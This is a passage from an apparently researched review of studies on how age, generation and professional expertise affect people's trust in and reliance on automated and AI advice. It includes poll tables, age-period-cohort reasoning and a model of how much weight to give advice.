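The older adults handled a wrong table as well as the younger adults did, but they took about 10 seconds per trial, compared with 5 for the younger group. The shortlist helped both groups much more when it was right than when it was wrong. Older adults scored higher on a questionnaire about complacency (a readiness to leave automation unchecked), but they were no more complacent in the task.

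### Why the results conflict

A single measure of how much someone follows an alarm system mixes two behaviors, acting on its alarms and trusting its silence. False alarms give people a reason to ignore the alarm, while missed problems give them a reason to check when the system is silent. In a 2006 experiment by Sanchez, described by Mayer and colleagues, people using a system that made only false alarms almost never acted on its alarms but almost always accepted its silence. People using a system that made only misses did the reverse. Both age groups adapted in this way, but the older adults adapted more slowly and less fully.

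Slow adaptation alone could produce opposite results in different experiments. If two people start out obeying every alarm from a system that often raises false ones, the person who adapts more slowly will look over-reliant. If they start out doubting a system that is nearly always right, the slower person will look under-reliant. The result would then depend on what participants expected at the start and how long the experimenter observed them.

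A short description of a system can also shift people's expectations of it. In the first 20 minutes of the warehouse task, younger adults who had read that the system was a proven product depended on it 58% of the time, compared with 41% for those who had read that the same system was an untested prototype. Differences in how experimenters introduce their aids could easily hide or create an age difference.

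Checking also disrupted work more in some tasks than in others. To look inside a truck, the warehouse manager had to hold down a key that hid the parcels and stopped work on them. A luggage screener already had the image in view. If older people find it harder to return to an interrupted task, they would have good reason to accept the warehouse system's advice more often. This is only a guess, because these experiments did not vary how disruptive checking was while keeping everything else the same.

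Time pressure is a related difficulty. Leidheiser allowed older adults 20 seconds per trial and younger adults 10, and Mayer and colleagues allowed older adults 10.5 seconds per parcel and younger adults 7. These adjustments make sense for studying reliance apart from speed, but they mean that the results describe older people who have the extra time they need. The results may be different at a bank that gives every loan officer the same four minutes per file.

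### What happens after a failure

How much people rely on a machine may matter less than how their reliance changes when it fails. Rovira, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019), in *Looking for Age Differences in Self-Driving Vehicles*, asked 86 younger and 52 older adults to read eight short stories about a self-driving car and rate their trust in it from 1 to 7. The car reached its destination in half of the stories and failed in the rest, for example by driving through a road closure marked with a small cone. Average trust did not clearly differ between the age groups, although opinion surveys had found older people warier of such cars. But the younger adults lowered their ratings more when the car failed.

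The younger adults thus discriminated more sharply between good and bad performance in their ratings. The evidence for this is modest, because the researchers measured stated trust, nobody rode in a car, and the age difference was not clear when they looked at the failures alone. The stories also told readers that the car had failed, so the experiment can't show which age group would have noticed the closed road without being told.

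Older adults may notice failures but still be slow to change what they do. Sanchez and colleagues report that older adults were better than younger adults at noticing drops in reliability in the experiment with status indicators. In the later experiment with false alarms and misses, older adults were slower to adjust their behaviour. The tasks differed, so this way of reconciling the results is tentative.

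Sanchez and colleagues saw older people adapt readily in their own kitchen experiment, which was still running when they described it. A display counted the ingredients a cook had added, with a delay of about 15 seconds. Some older cooks learned to add half of one ingredient and move on to another while the display caught up. Older cooks changed their methods to suit the display's limits more often than younger ones did. With only 24 participants planned, these observations need follow-up, but they suggest that older users can learn a machine's weaknesses.

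### Experiments with AI advice

The experiment in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* involved 216 people in the United Kingdom with an average age of 34. They used medical data to judge whether patients had cardiovascular disease, and match statistics to judge whether the home team had won a football match. When a machine-learning model disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 45% of the time. The chance of switching fell by 0.36 percentage points with each additional year of age, or about 11 points over 30 years.

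This finding came from an exploratory analysis of twelve personal characteristics, including five personality traits. Only age and openness to experience reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with twelve tests there is a fair chance that at least one will do so by luck. Judging by the average age, the sample also probably contained few people over 65, so extending the trend to a 75-year-old would be risky.

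The researchers did not report whether older participants rejected more right advice or more wrong advice. The overall results suggest that hardly any participants could tell right advice from wrong. They ended up right in 50% of their disagreements with the model in the medical cases and 46% in football, while switching at random equally often would have given about 50% and 45%. They even followed the model more in the medical cases, where it was right in 53% of disagreements, than in football, where it was right in 69%.

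If older participants were no better than younger ones at choosing which advice to reject, switching 11 percentage points less often would have lowered their accuracy in the disputed cases by nearly 3 points.

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found a tendency in the opposite direction. They asked 56 students and 74 people aged 65 to 83 about two well-known moral dilemmas. In the first, pulling a switch saves five people from a runaway trolley but sends it towards one other person. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. After participants answered, the experimenter played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, had them read the argument aloud and asked them again.

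| Changed sides after the argument | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 23% | 39% |
| Footbridge | 32% | 41% |

Across the two dilemmas, the difference between the age groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers also measured how far people's ratings moved, whether or not they changed sides. By this measure, older adults moved clearly further than younger adults in the switch dilemma but not in the footbridge dilemma.

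These dilemmas have no agreed right answer, so changing one's mind shows neither over-reliance nor good judgement. It may not show deference either, because the researchers did not also present the same arguments as coming from a human, and participants may have responded to the reasoning rather than its source. The arguments may also have fit older people's views better. Most participants first approved of pulling the switch and therefore read an argument against it, which often appealed to moral rules. Tamura and colleagues note that older adults tend to give such rules more weight than younger adults.

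The results of the two AI experiments can both be right, because the experiments compared different ages and used different tasks. One gave participants an answer to a factual question without reasons, and the other had them read aloud an argument about a moral question. For an employer, the more relevant comparison is between staff of 30 and staff of 60. The coin experiment is one of the few here with a separate middle-aged group, and that group weighted advice about as heavily as the other age groups did.

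### Possible explanations

Researchers who expected older people to rely more on machines often gave working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, as the reason. A person who loses track of an aid's past errors, or struggles to compare its answer with their own, may accept the aid's answer. Direct tests give this idea little support. In Leidheiser's experiment, older adults scored far lower on working memory than younger adults (23 out of 75, against 38), but the scores did not predict how complacent people were after he controlled for age. In the rental experiment, older adults with poorer working memory rated the novice's advice more highly, but this finding concerns their opinion of the advice rather than whether they followed it.

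Tamura and colleagues provide the best evidence that cognitive ability plays a role. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who changed sides had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who did not. In the switch dilemma, where the age gap was wider, scores were not clearly related to changing sides. Ability may help explain which older people change their minds on some questions, but not why older people as a group do so more often. The coin experiment can't settle what role ability plays, because its older participants, unusually, did as well on reasoning tests as the younger ones.

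A heavy workload might make older people more likely to accept a machine's recommendations. Leidheiser tested a version of this idea by varying how much information participants had to handle, and found no extra complacency among older adults with the longer table. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Cognitive Workload in Automated Knowledge Work Environments*, automation reduced people's mental workload, and age did not clearly change the effect. Neither result supports the workload explanation, but the double time limit in Leidheiser's task may have removed the strain that was supposed to make older adults complacent.

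Confidence is the best-supported predictor of individual reliance. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, each extra point of confidence on a 100-point scale lowered the chance of switching by about half a percentage point. In the switch dilemma, people who were less sure of their first answer were also more likely to abandon it. But confidence explains differences between age groups poorly. The older adults in the dilemma experiment were more confident than the students and still changed their answers at least as often. In the experiment with medical and football predictions, the effect of age remained after the researchers controlled for confidence, attitudes to AI and interest in technology.

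The remaining possible explanation is unfamiliarity, which could make newcomers to chatbots either wary of them or impressed by them. In the dilemma experiment, 84% of the younger participants had used a system such as ChatGPT, compared with 12% of the older ones. Experience did not predict who changed sides, and the age difference in the switch dilemma remained after Tamura and colleagues adjusted for experience. However, only nine of the older participants had used such a system and only nine of the younger ones had not, so separating age from experience depends heavily on these 18 people.

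## Are the differences due to age or to generation?

The older participants in these experiments also belonged to an earlier generation than the students. A woman who is 72 in 2026 was born in about 1954 and probably first used a computer as an adult. If she gives advice more weight than a student does, she may have come to do so as she grew older, or people born around 1954 may have done so all their lives. If ageing is the cause, a bank can expect today's young loan officers to come to resemble today's older ones, but if year of birth is the cause, its staff will change only as one generation retires and another replaces it.

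An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, and a cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times. A period effect occurs when events at a given time change everyone at once, as the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 may have done.

### Why the three effects are hard to separate

In a single survey, someone who is a year older was also born a year earlier. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data*, express what such a survey measures as a subtraction:

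difference per year of age = age effect − cohort effect

Here the age effect is the change with each year of growing older, and the cohort effect is the change with each later year of birth. Suppose trust in AI, on a 100-point scale, is one point lower for each year of age. People may lose a point a year as they grow older, with no difference between birth years. The same gap would appear if people never changed but each birth year started out one point more trusting than the last. It would also appear if people gained a point a year and each birth year started two points higher than the last.

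Repeating the survey is of limited help because different causes can produce the same results. In one hypothetical case, people lose one point of trust with each year of age and nothing else matters. In another, age has no effect, but everyone loses one point each calendar year and people born each year start one point higher than those born the year before. In both cases, someone who is 30 and scores 70 in 2021 will score 65 in 2026, and people who are 30 in 2026 will score 70. The results will stay identical however often the survey is repeated, but a bank's young staff will lose trust because of their age in the first case and because of changes affecting everyone in the second.

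Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, works through a similar example and concludes that no statistical technique can tell such scenarios apart using the data alone. Techniques that seem to do so contain a hidden assumption. According to *Thinking Clearly About Age, Period, and Cohort Effects*, the problem would remain even if researchers observed the whole population.

The difficulty concerns steady trends, though. With surveys from several years, researchers can detect sudden jumps and bends. If they have good reason to set a limit on one of the effects, they can also work out what that limit implies for the other two. Fosse and Winship recommend this approach because readers can see the assumption and dispute it.

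### Five years of American opinion

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the percentages who were more concerned:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
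| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65+ | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern among adults under 30 rose by 24 points. Headlines about a wary new generation suggest that worried newcomers replaced more relaxed people in that bracket, and simple arithmetic can test this. The bracket covers 12 years of age. Between 2021 and 2026 the people who had been 25 to 29 left it, and people who had been 13 to 17 entered. Five twelfths of the bracket therefore changed. If the people who stayed kept their opinions, then

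24 = 5/12 × (newcomers' percentage − leavers' percentage)

and the gap between newcomers and leavers must be 57.6 points. If the leavers were typical of their bracket, at 31%, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited. The rise of 8 points from 2025 to 2026 is harder still to explain in this way, because only one twelfth of the bracket changed. The gap would have to be 96 points, with nearly all the new 18-year-olds worried and hardly any of the people who had just turned 30.

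A second series of polls shows a change too large for generational replacement alone to explain. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Two of the bracket's twelve birth years changed in that time, so replacement alone would require a gap of 120 percentage points between the people who entered the bracket and those who left it, when the largest possible gap is 100.

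The calculation assumes that people are spread evenly over the ages in the bracket, that the surveys were whole years apart and that the same sorts of people agreed to answer each time. It also ignores sampling error. If about 400 of Pew's 3,488 respondents in 2026 were under 30, and a similar number the year before, a change between two surveys has a margin of error of about 7 points. The true rise from 2025 to 2026 could be as small as one point, which replacement could easily explain. But the five-year rise would still be at least 17 points, and replacement would need a gap of about 41 points to explain it.

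So people who stayed in the bracket must have changed their minds. Ageing alone can't explain the rise, because the bracket's members are always 18 to 29. There would also have to be a cohort effect, with people born each year nearly 5 points more worried than those born the year before were at the same age. But within any one survey, younger people are no more worried than the oldest group. Ageing would therefore have to offset the cohort effect by making everybody about 5 points more worried with each year of life, and a group that started at 31% would reach 100% within 15 years.

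A rough estimate of the period effect needs only a milder assumption, that growing a year older changes concern by at most half a point in either direction. Concern among all adults rose by 15 points over the five years, from 37% to 52%, and within a single survey it rises by about 0.2 points per year of age. The cohort effect must then lie between −0.7 and 0.3 points per birth year, and the period effect between about 13 and 19 points. Most of the change is therefore a period effect, unless ageing affects concern far more than anyone has suggested.

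From 2021 to 2023, concern rose in every age group, most among people over 50. From 2023 to 2026, it rose by another 13 points among people under 30 and by 3 among those aged 30 to 49, but fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Over the whole period, concern changed most in the youngest group. Bell compares such combinations of age and period to a war, which kills people in particular years but mostly young men.

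Fear for jobs is an obvious possible explanation. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But people aged 50 to 64 are about as likely to expect this (72%), and they became less concerned about AI overall. Perhaps the same forecast is more alarming at the start of a career than near its end, though the pollsters did not test this.

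The gap between the youngest and oldest brackets was 12 points in 2021, 20 in 2024 and 4 in 2026. If the gap were due to traits that people acquire in childhood and keep for life, most of it would not have disappeared in two years. A researcher who had only the 2024 survey might have described a relaxed young generation and an anxious old one.

A cohort effect may still develop. If people who were under 30 in 2026 are still unusually wary at 45, these years will have had a lasting effect on their generation. Pew Research Center now compares generations only when it has data on each of them at a similar age, which usually takes decades of surveys. Nobody has such data on chatbots, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

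These polls also measure worry about AI's place in society, which is an even less direct measure of deference than stated trust. A loan officer who fears that a program will take her job may still think its advice is excellent.

### A chatbot rated by four generations

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) come closer to studying advice in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*. They had 1,485 American adults ask a simulated chatbot 20 prewritten questions about cooking, travel, careers, health and medication. Participants clicked to send each question and received a scripted answer, which some also heard in a synthetic voice. They rated each answer's accuracy and risk, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy the system was.

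Generation Z, who were 18 to 26 years old, trusted it least. Their odds of giving a higher trust rating were 36% lower than the average for the four generations. Generation X, aged 43 to 57, trusted it somewhat more than average, with odds 24% higher, while Millennials and Baby Boomers did not clearly differ from the average. The result for Generation Z held after the researchers adjusted for education, race, ethnicity and gender. The adjustment was useful because half of the Generation Z participants were Hispanic, compared with 5% of the Baby Boomers.

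The researchers also tested whether generation or age better described the ratings. For each rating, they fitted one model in which every generation had its own average and another in which the rating rose or fell in a straight line with age. They compared the two models by AICc, which measures how closely a model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. As a rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 means little and a difference of more than 10 is decisive.

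| Rating | Better model | Lead in AICc |
|---|---|---|
| Overall trustworthiness | Generation | 2.9 |
| Human-likeness, total score | Generation | 3.0 |
| Accuracy of the answers | Generation | 20.1 |
| Competence | Age | 4.5 |
| Emotional trust (e.g. "honest") | Age | 7.5 |
| Willingness to check elsewhere | Age | 17.4 |

Comparing a generation model with an age model can't distinguish cohort effects from age patterns, although Cohn and colleagues present it as a way to do so. In a single survey, the four generations are simply four age groups. The age model does better when ratings roughly follow a straight line by age, and the generation model does better otherwise. On accuracy, Generation Z and the Baby Boomers gave below-average ratings, and the two generations between them gave above-average ones. A straight line can't fit that hump, but ageing could produce it as easily as year of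 birth could, for instance if people in mid-career find quick answers most useful.

Knowledge from outside the survey can sometimes do what the model comparison can't. Older participants were more willing than younger ones to check answers about health and medication, and less willing to check answers about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues point out that most people over 60 have at least one health condition and that many take several medicines. Today's 25-year-olds will probably be in the same position at 70, so this looks like an age effect. (Participants only said that they would check; nobody observed whether they did.)

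All the scripted answers were accurate, so Generation Z's lower ratings were too low and do not show that its members were better at spotting mistakes. The experiment would have needed to include some wrong answers to show which generation was better at rejecting them.

The age ranges also fit a survey taken in about 2023, three years before the article appeared. In Pew's survey of that year, adults under 30 were the least concerned about AI of any age group, but in this experiment the under-30s trusted the chatbot least. People's feelings about AI in society seem to be a poor predictor of how they rate a particular system's answers, let alone whether they act on them.

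The boundaries between generations also add some noise. Cohen objects in *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels* that the labels cover arbitrary spans of 16 to 19 birth years. Writers also disagree on the dates. Someone born in 1996 is a Millennial in the scheme that Cohn and colleagues use but a member of Generation Z in the one that Bell cites.

### Are young people "digital natives"?

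A popular argument for a generational difference is that people who grew up with digital technology are "digital natives", more at home with it than people who first used it as adults. This might mean that young people use AI advice more, but people often take it to mean that young people also trust the advice more or judge it better.

They do use it more than people over 50. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, report on a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026:

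| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Very or extremely confident in using them | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| Expect AI to affect society badly | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |

The main divide in use falls at about age 50, which is not where we would expect it if childhood mattered most. People aged 30 to 49 are as likely as those under 30 to use chatbots daily. They caught up quickly. In 2024, only 41% of them had used a chatbot, compared with 55% of people under 30, though Pew changed the wording slightly between the surveys. Jobs may have more to do with this than upbringing, since 43% of employed people aged 30 to 49 use chatbots for work, as do 41% of employed people under 30.

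About 47% of chatbot users under 30 feel very or extremely confident using them, compared with about 26% of users aged 65 or over (the third row of the table divided by the first). But the under-30s are also the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, and a fifth of them think chatbots hurt their own creativity.

Heavy use of AI does not lead young people to trust it as much as the "native" story suggests. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers more than 1,500 Americans aged 14 to 29, about half of whom use AI at least weekly. Asked which work they would trust more, 69% of those with jobs chose work done without AI, 28% chose work done with its help, and almost nobody chose work done by AI alone. Even among daily users, the share who felt excited about AI fell by 18 percentage points in a year, to 44%.

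Gallup did not ask older workers these questions, so we can't tell from the 69% whether Generation Z is unusual. Older workers might have given the same answer or a more sceptical one. The result is still evidence against the idea that growing up with digital technology makes people trust whatever AI produces.

A survey that covers all ages allows a better test. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 American adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI. Trust rose with use, from 20% of people who never used AI in their personal lives to 80% of those who used it daily. We can use these figures to calculate how much each age group would trust AI if trust depended only on use, assuming that the users in every group have the same mix of daily and occasional use.

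| | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–59 | 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in personal life | 73% | 65% | 66% | 50% |
| Trust expected from use alone | 55% | 51% | 52% | 44% |
| Actual trust ("some" or "a lot") | 55% | 42% | 55% | 50% |

The youngest adults trust AI exactly as much as their use of it would predict, so no generation effect is needed to explain their trust. If the four groups were of similar size, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 points, so only the low trust among people aged 30 to 44 stands out. NORC suggests that this group, roughly the Millennials, grew sceptical after watching technology bubbles burst. But Millennials gave the chatbot's answers the highest accuracy ratings in the experiment by Cohn and colleagues, and it is easy to find a plausible generational explanation for either result.

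Cohn and colleagues summarise a few studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated material. Among German speakers aged 18 to 64, younger people were better at detecting artificial audio but not artificial images or text. People aged 13 to 23 generally could not tell AI text from human text, but the older ones did better. Recognising AI-generated material is a different skill from recognising AI's mistakes, but if digital natives had a general instinct for AI, it should appear in these results.

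The label is also premature, because the oldest members of Generation Z were about 25 when ChatGPT appeared, and someone who turned 18 in 2026 was 14. They grew up with search engines and social media, which may or may not have prepared them to weigh a chatbot's advice. The first people to have chatbots throughout their schooling are still children, and having chatbots does not guarantee that they will acquire the skills to check AI. Among adults, the experiments in which people could act on advice found no consistent effect of age.

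### Why surveys disagree

American polls from 2026 differ from the usual pattern. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that younger people are more positive about AI whatever its use. The Economics Observatory, a website on economic research, reports that in every country in Pew's international survey of spring 2025, people over 50 were more likely than those aged 18 to 34 to be mainly concerned about AI. The figures were 46% and 31% in the United Kingdom, and 59% and 18% in Greece.

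The findings differ partly because they come from different years. The review could only cover research up to 2025, and in the United States young people were still clearly less worried than older people in 2024. The findings also vary by country, as the difference between the British and Greek age gaps shows. Surveys recruit respondents in different ways too, which can create a link between age and trust that does not exist in the population.

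The strongest link between age and trust in any of these surveys comes from Poland. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Generative AI use before medical visits*, asked 1,044 adults to rate their trust in AI from 1 to 5. Among those who had used AI for health questions, the average was 4.1 at ages 18 to 24, 4.2 at 25 to 34 and 2.9 at 35 to 44, and it kept falling, to 1.8 at 65 and over. The correlation between age and trust was −0.76, so age accounts for more than half of the variation in how people ranked on trust. In the NORC survey, by contrast, trust was 55% in the youngest group and 50% in the oldest.

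NORC drew a nationally representative sample, whereas Wójcik and colleagues recruited through Instagram. They first posted the invitation on the first author's account, which is mainly about AI and its uses at work. They then asked the owners of 15 other accounts, on subjects from beauty to parenting, to share it, and in the end 101 accounts did. People aged 65 and over made up 4.6% of the sample but about 25% of Polish adults.

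A survey can distort the link between age and trust if the young and old people who answer are unrepresentative of their age groups in different ways. Having too few older respondents would not by itself distort it. Suppose half of each age group rates its trust in AI at 4 and half at 2, so the average is 3 at every age. Suppose also that young enthusiasts are four times as likely to answer the survey as young sceptics, because they follow accounts about AI, while the reverse is true among the old, perhaps because the subject annoys the sceptics. The young respondents will then average 3.6 and the old ones 2.4. A larger sample recruited in the same way would show the same false gap.

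Nobody can check whether something like this happened in Poland, because all the accounts shared the same link and the researchers could not tell which account each respondent came from. They adjusted the sample to match the age, sex and education of Polish adults, which lowered average trust from 3.25 to between 2.8 and 2.9. That corrects for having too few older people, but the older people who responded may still be unrepresentative of their age group. Wójcik and colleagues warn that selection may have affected the size of the correlation between age and trust, and possibly its direction. Given the wide gaps that Pew found in other countries, I would not be surprised if trust falls with age in Poland, but a correlation of −0.76 is too strong to take at face value.

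Of the 519 people who had consulted AI before a medical visit, 28% had at some point skipped a visit because the AI suggested they did not need one. Each extra point of trust was associated with 1.9 times the odds of having done so, while age made no clear difference once the researchers adjusted for trust and other characteristics. They also asked all 1,044 respondents whom they would believe if a doctor's diagnosis contradicted an AI's earlier suggestion. About 94% chose the doctor and 6% were undecided. Nobody chose the AI, even among the 25- to 34-year-olds, who trusted it most.

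## Do experts give algorithmic advice too little weight?

Professionals tend to adjust their judgments less in response to advice than lay people do, and in some experiments this made them less accurate. But an expert who is already accurate has less to gain from advice, so giving it little weight can be correct. Whether experts defer too little depends on how their accuracy compares with the algorithm's, which can't be reliably judged from their job titles.

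### Security professionals and baseball fans

In their fourth experiment, Logg and colleagues tested whether professionals share the preference for algorithmic advice they had found among lay people. They recruited 70 people who worked in American national security, mostly for the government or its contractors, and 301 people from an online work platform. Each participant made four estimates and could revise each one after seeing advice. One estimate was the weight of the person in the photograph from the earlier experiments. The other three were forecasts, made in 2016, about car sales, sanctions and Brexit. The advice on the forecasts was the average prediction from a public forecasting tournament. Some participants read that it came from the tournament's forecasters, and others that it came from an algorithm.

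Lay participants gave the advice more weight when it carried the algorithm label. Professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 0.3 typical for advice from other people. They discounted advice in general, so this was not algorithm aversion. The gap between professionals and lay people (d = 0.60) was about twice as large as the gap between the two labels (d = 0.29). Logg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which experienced lawyers similarly gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did.

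The professionals' reluctance seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. The two groups forecast about equally well when they thought the advice came from people, but the lay participants did better when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues measured accuracy by the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between a forecast and what happened.

| Forecast | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
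|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers over 80,000 battery cars in 2016 | 20% | No (76,230) | 0.08 |
| A North American or EU government imposes sanctions over cyber attacks or espionage by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes, on December 29 | 1.55 |
| The UK formally starts to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice averaged 0.68, which is worse than answering "50%" every time, though it could still help people whose own forecasts were worse. These scores depended heavily on luck. If Tesla had sold 5% more cars, the advice on that question would have scored 1.28, and if the sanctions had come a week later, the advice on them would have scored 0.03. Three questions are too few to show how much accuracy professionals generally lose by discounting advice.

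The two groups differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, and their average age was 46, against 39 for the lay group. The professionals were not full-time forecasters. Asked how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 ("barely ever") to 7 ("multiple times a day"), they gave a rating of 3.7, against 2.3 for the lay participants.

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) studied how people who know a subject use a simple rule, in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*. Sieck and Arkes (2005) describe the experiment in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball. For each of 19 years, they then picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award, using the players' batting figures and their teams' positions in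 the standings. The researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time, which is about 14 of the 19 awards. Guessing would get about 6 right.

People who did badly on the quiz followed the rule more and picked more winners. The knowledgeable participants were more confident and did worse.

These participants knew a lot about baseball, but that did not make them experts at predicting award votes. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) define expertise as knowledge from experience or training that leads to superior performance the person can reproduce. Many people with a reputation for expertise fail this test. In early studies that Larrick and Feiler describe, practising clinical psychologists were no better at psychological diagnosis than psychology students.

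### When is a low weight a mistake?

Suppose the bank's loan officers value houses that borrowers offer as security, and its program values them too. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of an officer's errors and a the spread of the program's, both in thousands of dollars. Assume that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. If the officer gives the program a weight of w, her average squared error will be

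(1 − w)²s² + w²a²

which is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + a²)

The table applies this to a program with an error spread of 10.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Error without the program (s) | 20 | 8 |
| Best weight on the program | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Error at the best weight | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| Error at a weight of 0.3 | 14.3 | 6.4 |
| Error at a weight of 0.8 | 8.9 | 8.2 |

A weight of 0.3 is a serious mistake for the novice but leaves the expert almost as accurate as she could be. If the expert used the novice's weight of 0.8, she would do slightly worse than if she ignored the program altogether. So even if both groups used advice perfectly, an experiment would find that experts gave it about half as much weight as novices did.

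The errors of officers and programs are rarely unrelated in practice. If both rely on the same outdated sales records, they will tend to miss in the same direction. With a correlation of r between their errors, the best weight becomes

w = (s² − rsa) / (s² + a² − 2rsa)

If a person's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the program's, the best weight on the program's advice falls from 0.39 to 0.29 for the expert and rises from 0.80 to 1 for the novice. At a correlation of 0.8, the expert should ignore the program. Shared errors reduce the gain from combining two opinions, so the more accurate one should count for more.

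Whatever the correlation, the best weight for the algorithm's advice is below 0.5 only if the person is more accurate than the algorithm. The security professionals gave a weight below 0.3 to the average forecast from a whole tournament, which could be best only if they were more accurate than that average. Nothing in their scores suggests that they were. The formula fits one-off events only roughly, but the professionals were probably giving the advice too little weight.

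Private information makes it harder to test whether experts give algorithmic advice too little weight. A loan officer may have visited a house and seen that the roof leaks, which isn't in the program's data. Her estimate for that house is much more accurate than the program's, so she should give the program little weight, even if it is more accurate on most houses. An expert who used private information well would give the algorithm very different weights in different cases, so her average weight would reveal little about whether she was using the advice properly.

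### Tutors and quiz players

Two recent experiments compare experts' accuracy with that of the AI advising them. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Effective praise is sincere and specific, and refers to the student's effort instead of talent. Everyone first read guidelines and examples, then judged 20 responses on their own and 80 with a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-4, which was right 80% of the time.

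According to the published averages, tutors gave a wrong answer in 19.5% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 13.1% for the online participants. Where the AI was wrong, tutors gave the same wrong answer in 66.0% of cases and online participants in 74.4%. But these averages include the cases that people judged without seeing the AI's verdict. Leaving those out gives a clearer picture:

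| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 70% | 80% |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.41 |

The tutors agreed with the AI less often than the online participants did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The two groups were practically equal in their ability to tell right advice from wrong, as measured by d′. Because most of the advice was right, the tutors' greater scepticism lowered their accuracy. Working without AI, they were no more accurate than the online participants and less accurate than the AI, so they had no good reason to give its advice less weight.

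Agreement rates overstate reliance, but that matters less for comparing the groups, because they performed so similarly without AI. The difference is harder to attribute to tutoring experience. The tutors' average age was 22 and the online participants' was 39, so the "experts" were also much younger. The task may also have given trained tutors little chance to use their skills, since everyone had just read the criteria.

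Experts did much better in a quiz tournament. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) followed 23 experienced players in nine teams. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AI systems' answers, confidence ratings and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82%. When a team's first answer was wrong and an AI offered the correct one, the team failed to take it 3.9% of the time. When the first answer was right, an AI misled the team 1.7% of the time.

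The players missed useful advice more often than bad advice misled them, but both rates were low. In the ten pooled datasets described earlier, people who disagreed with an AI rejected 66% of its correct answers.

One reason is that in about half of the cases, the team had no answer or doubted the one it had. In those cases, it took an AI's answer 96% of the time. When a team had a wrong answer and one of the AIs agreed with it, the team missed the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The overall rates are also based on few mistakes, at most about 30 missed opportunities and 10 cases of being misled.

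The players' knowledge also helped them choose between the two AIs. When the AIs disagreed and a team revised its answer, it usually relied on its own knowledge of the subject, and about nine in ten of those choices were right. When a team relied on the AIs' stated confidence instead, only about half were right. A player who can't recall a composer's name may still recognise the right one or immediately reject a wrong one when an AI suggests it, but a security analyst can't recognise a correct forecast this way.

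*AI, Take the Wheel* reports two different findings on whether the best players used AI best. In the main analysis, a team's skill at answering questions did not predict its skill at using AI. Some strong teams rejected too much advice, some weak teams accepted too much, and teams in the middle struck the best balance. According to an appendix, however, stronger players were better calibrated: the gap between their trust and the AI's performance was 8%, compared with 22% for weaker players. Nine teams are too few to settle the question. The tournament also had no lay players, so it can't show whether experts give AI less weight than other people would.

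### People who think they are experts

Someone deciding how much weight to give an algorithm knows what she believes about her own ability, but not the true spread of her errors. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, measured this belief. They had 455 people make eight decisions about matters such as credit cards and retirement savings. An AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it abstained on two decisions, showing only "No advice available". The researchers compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

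| Advice accepted | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

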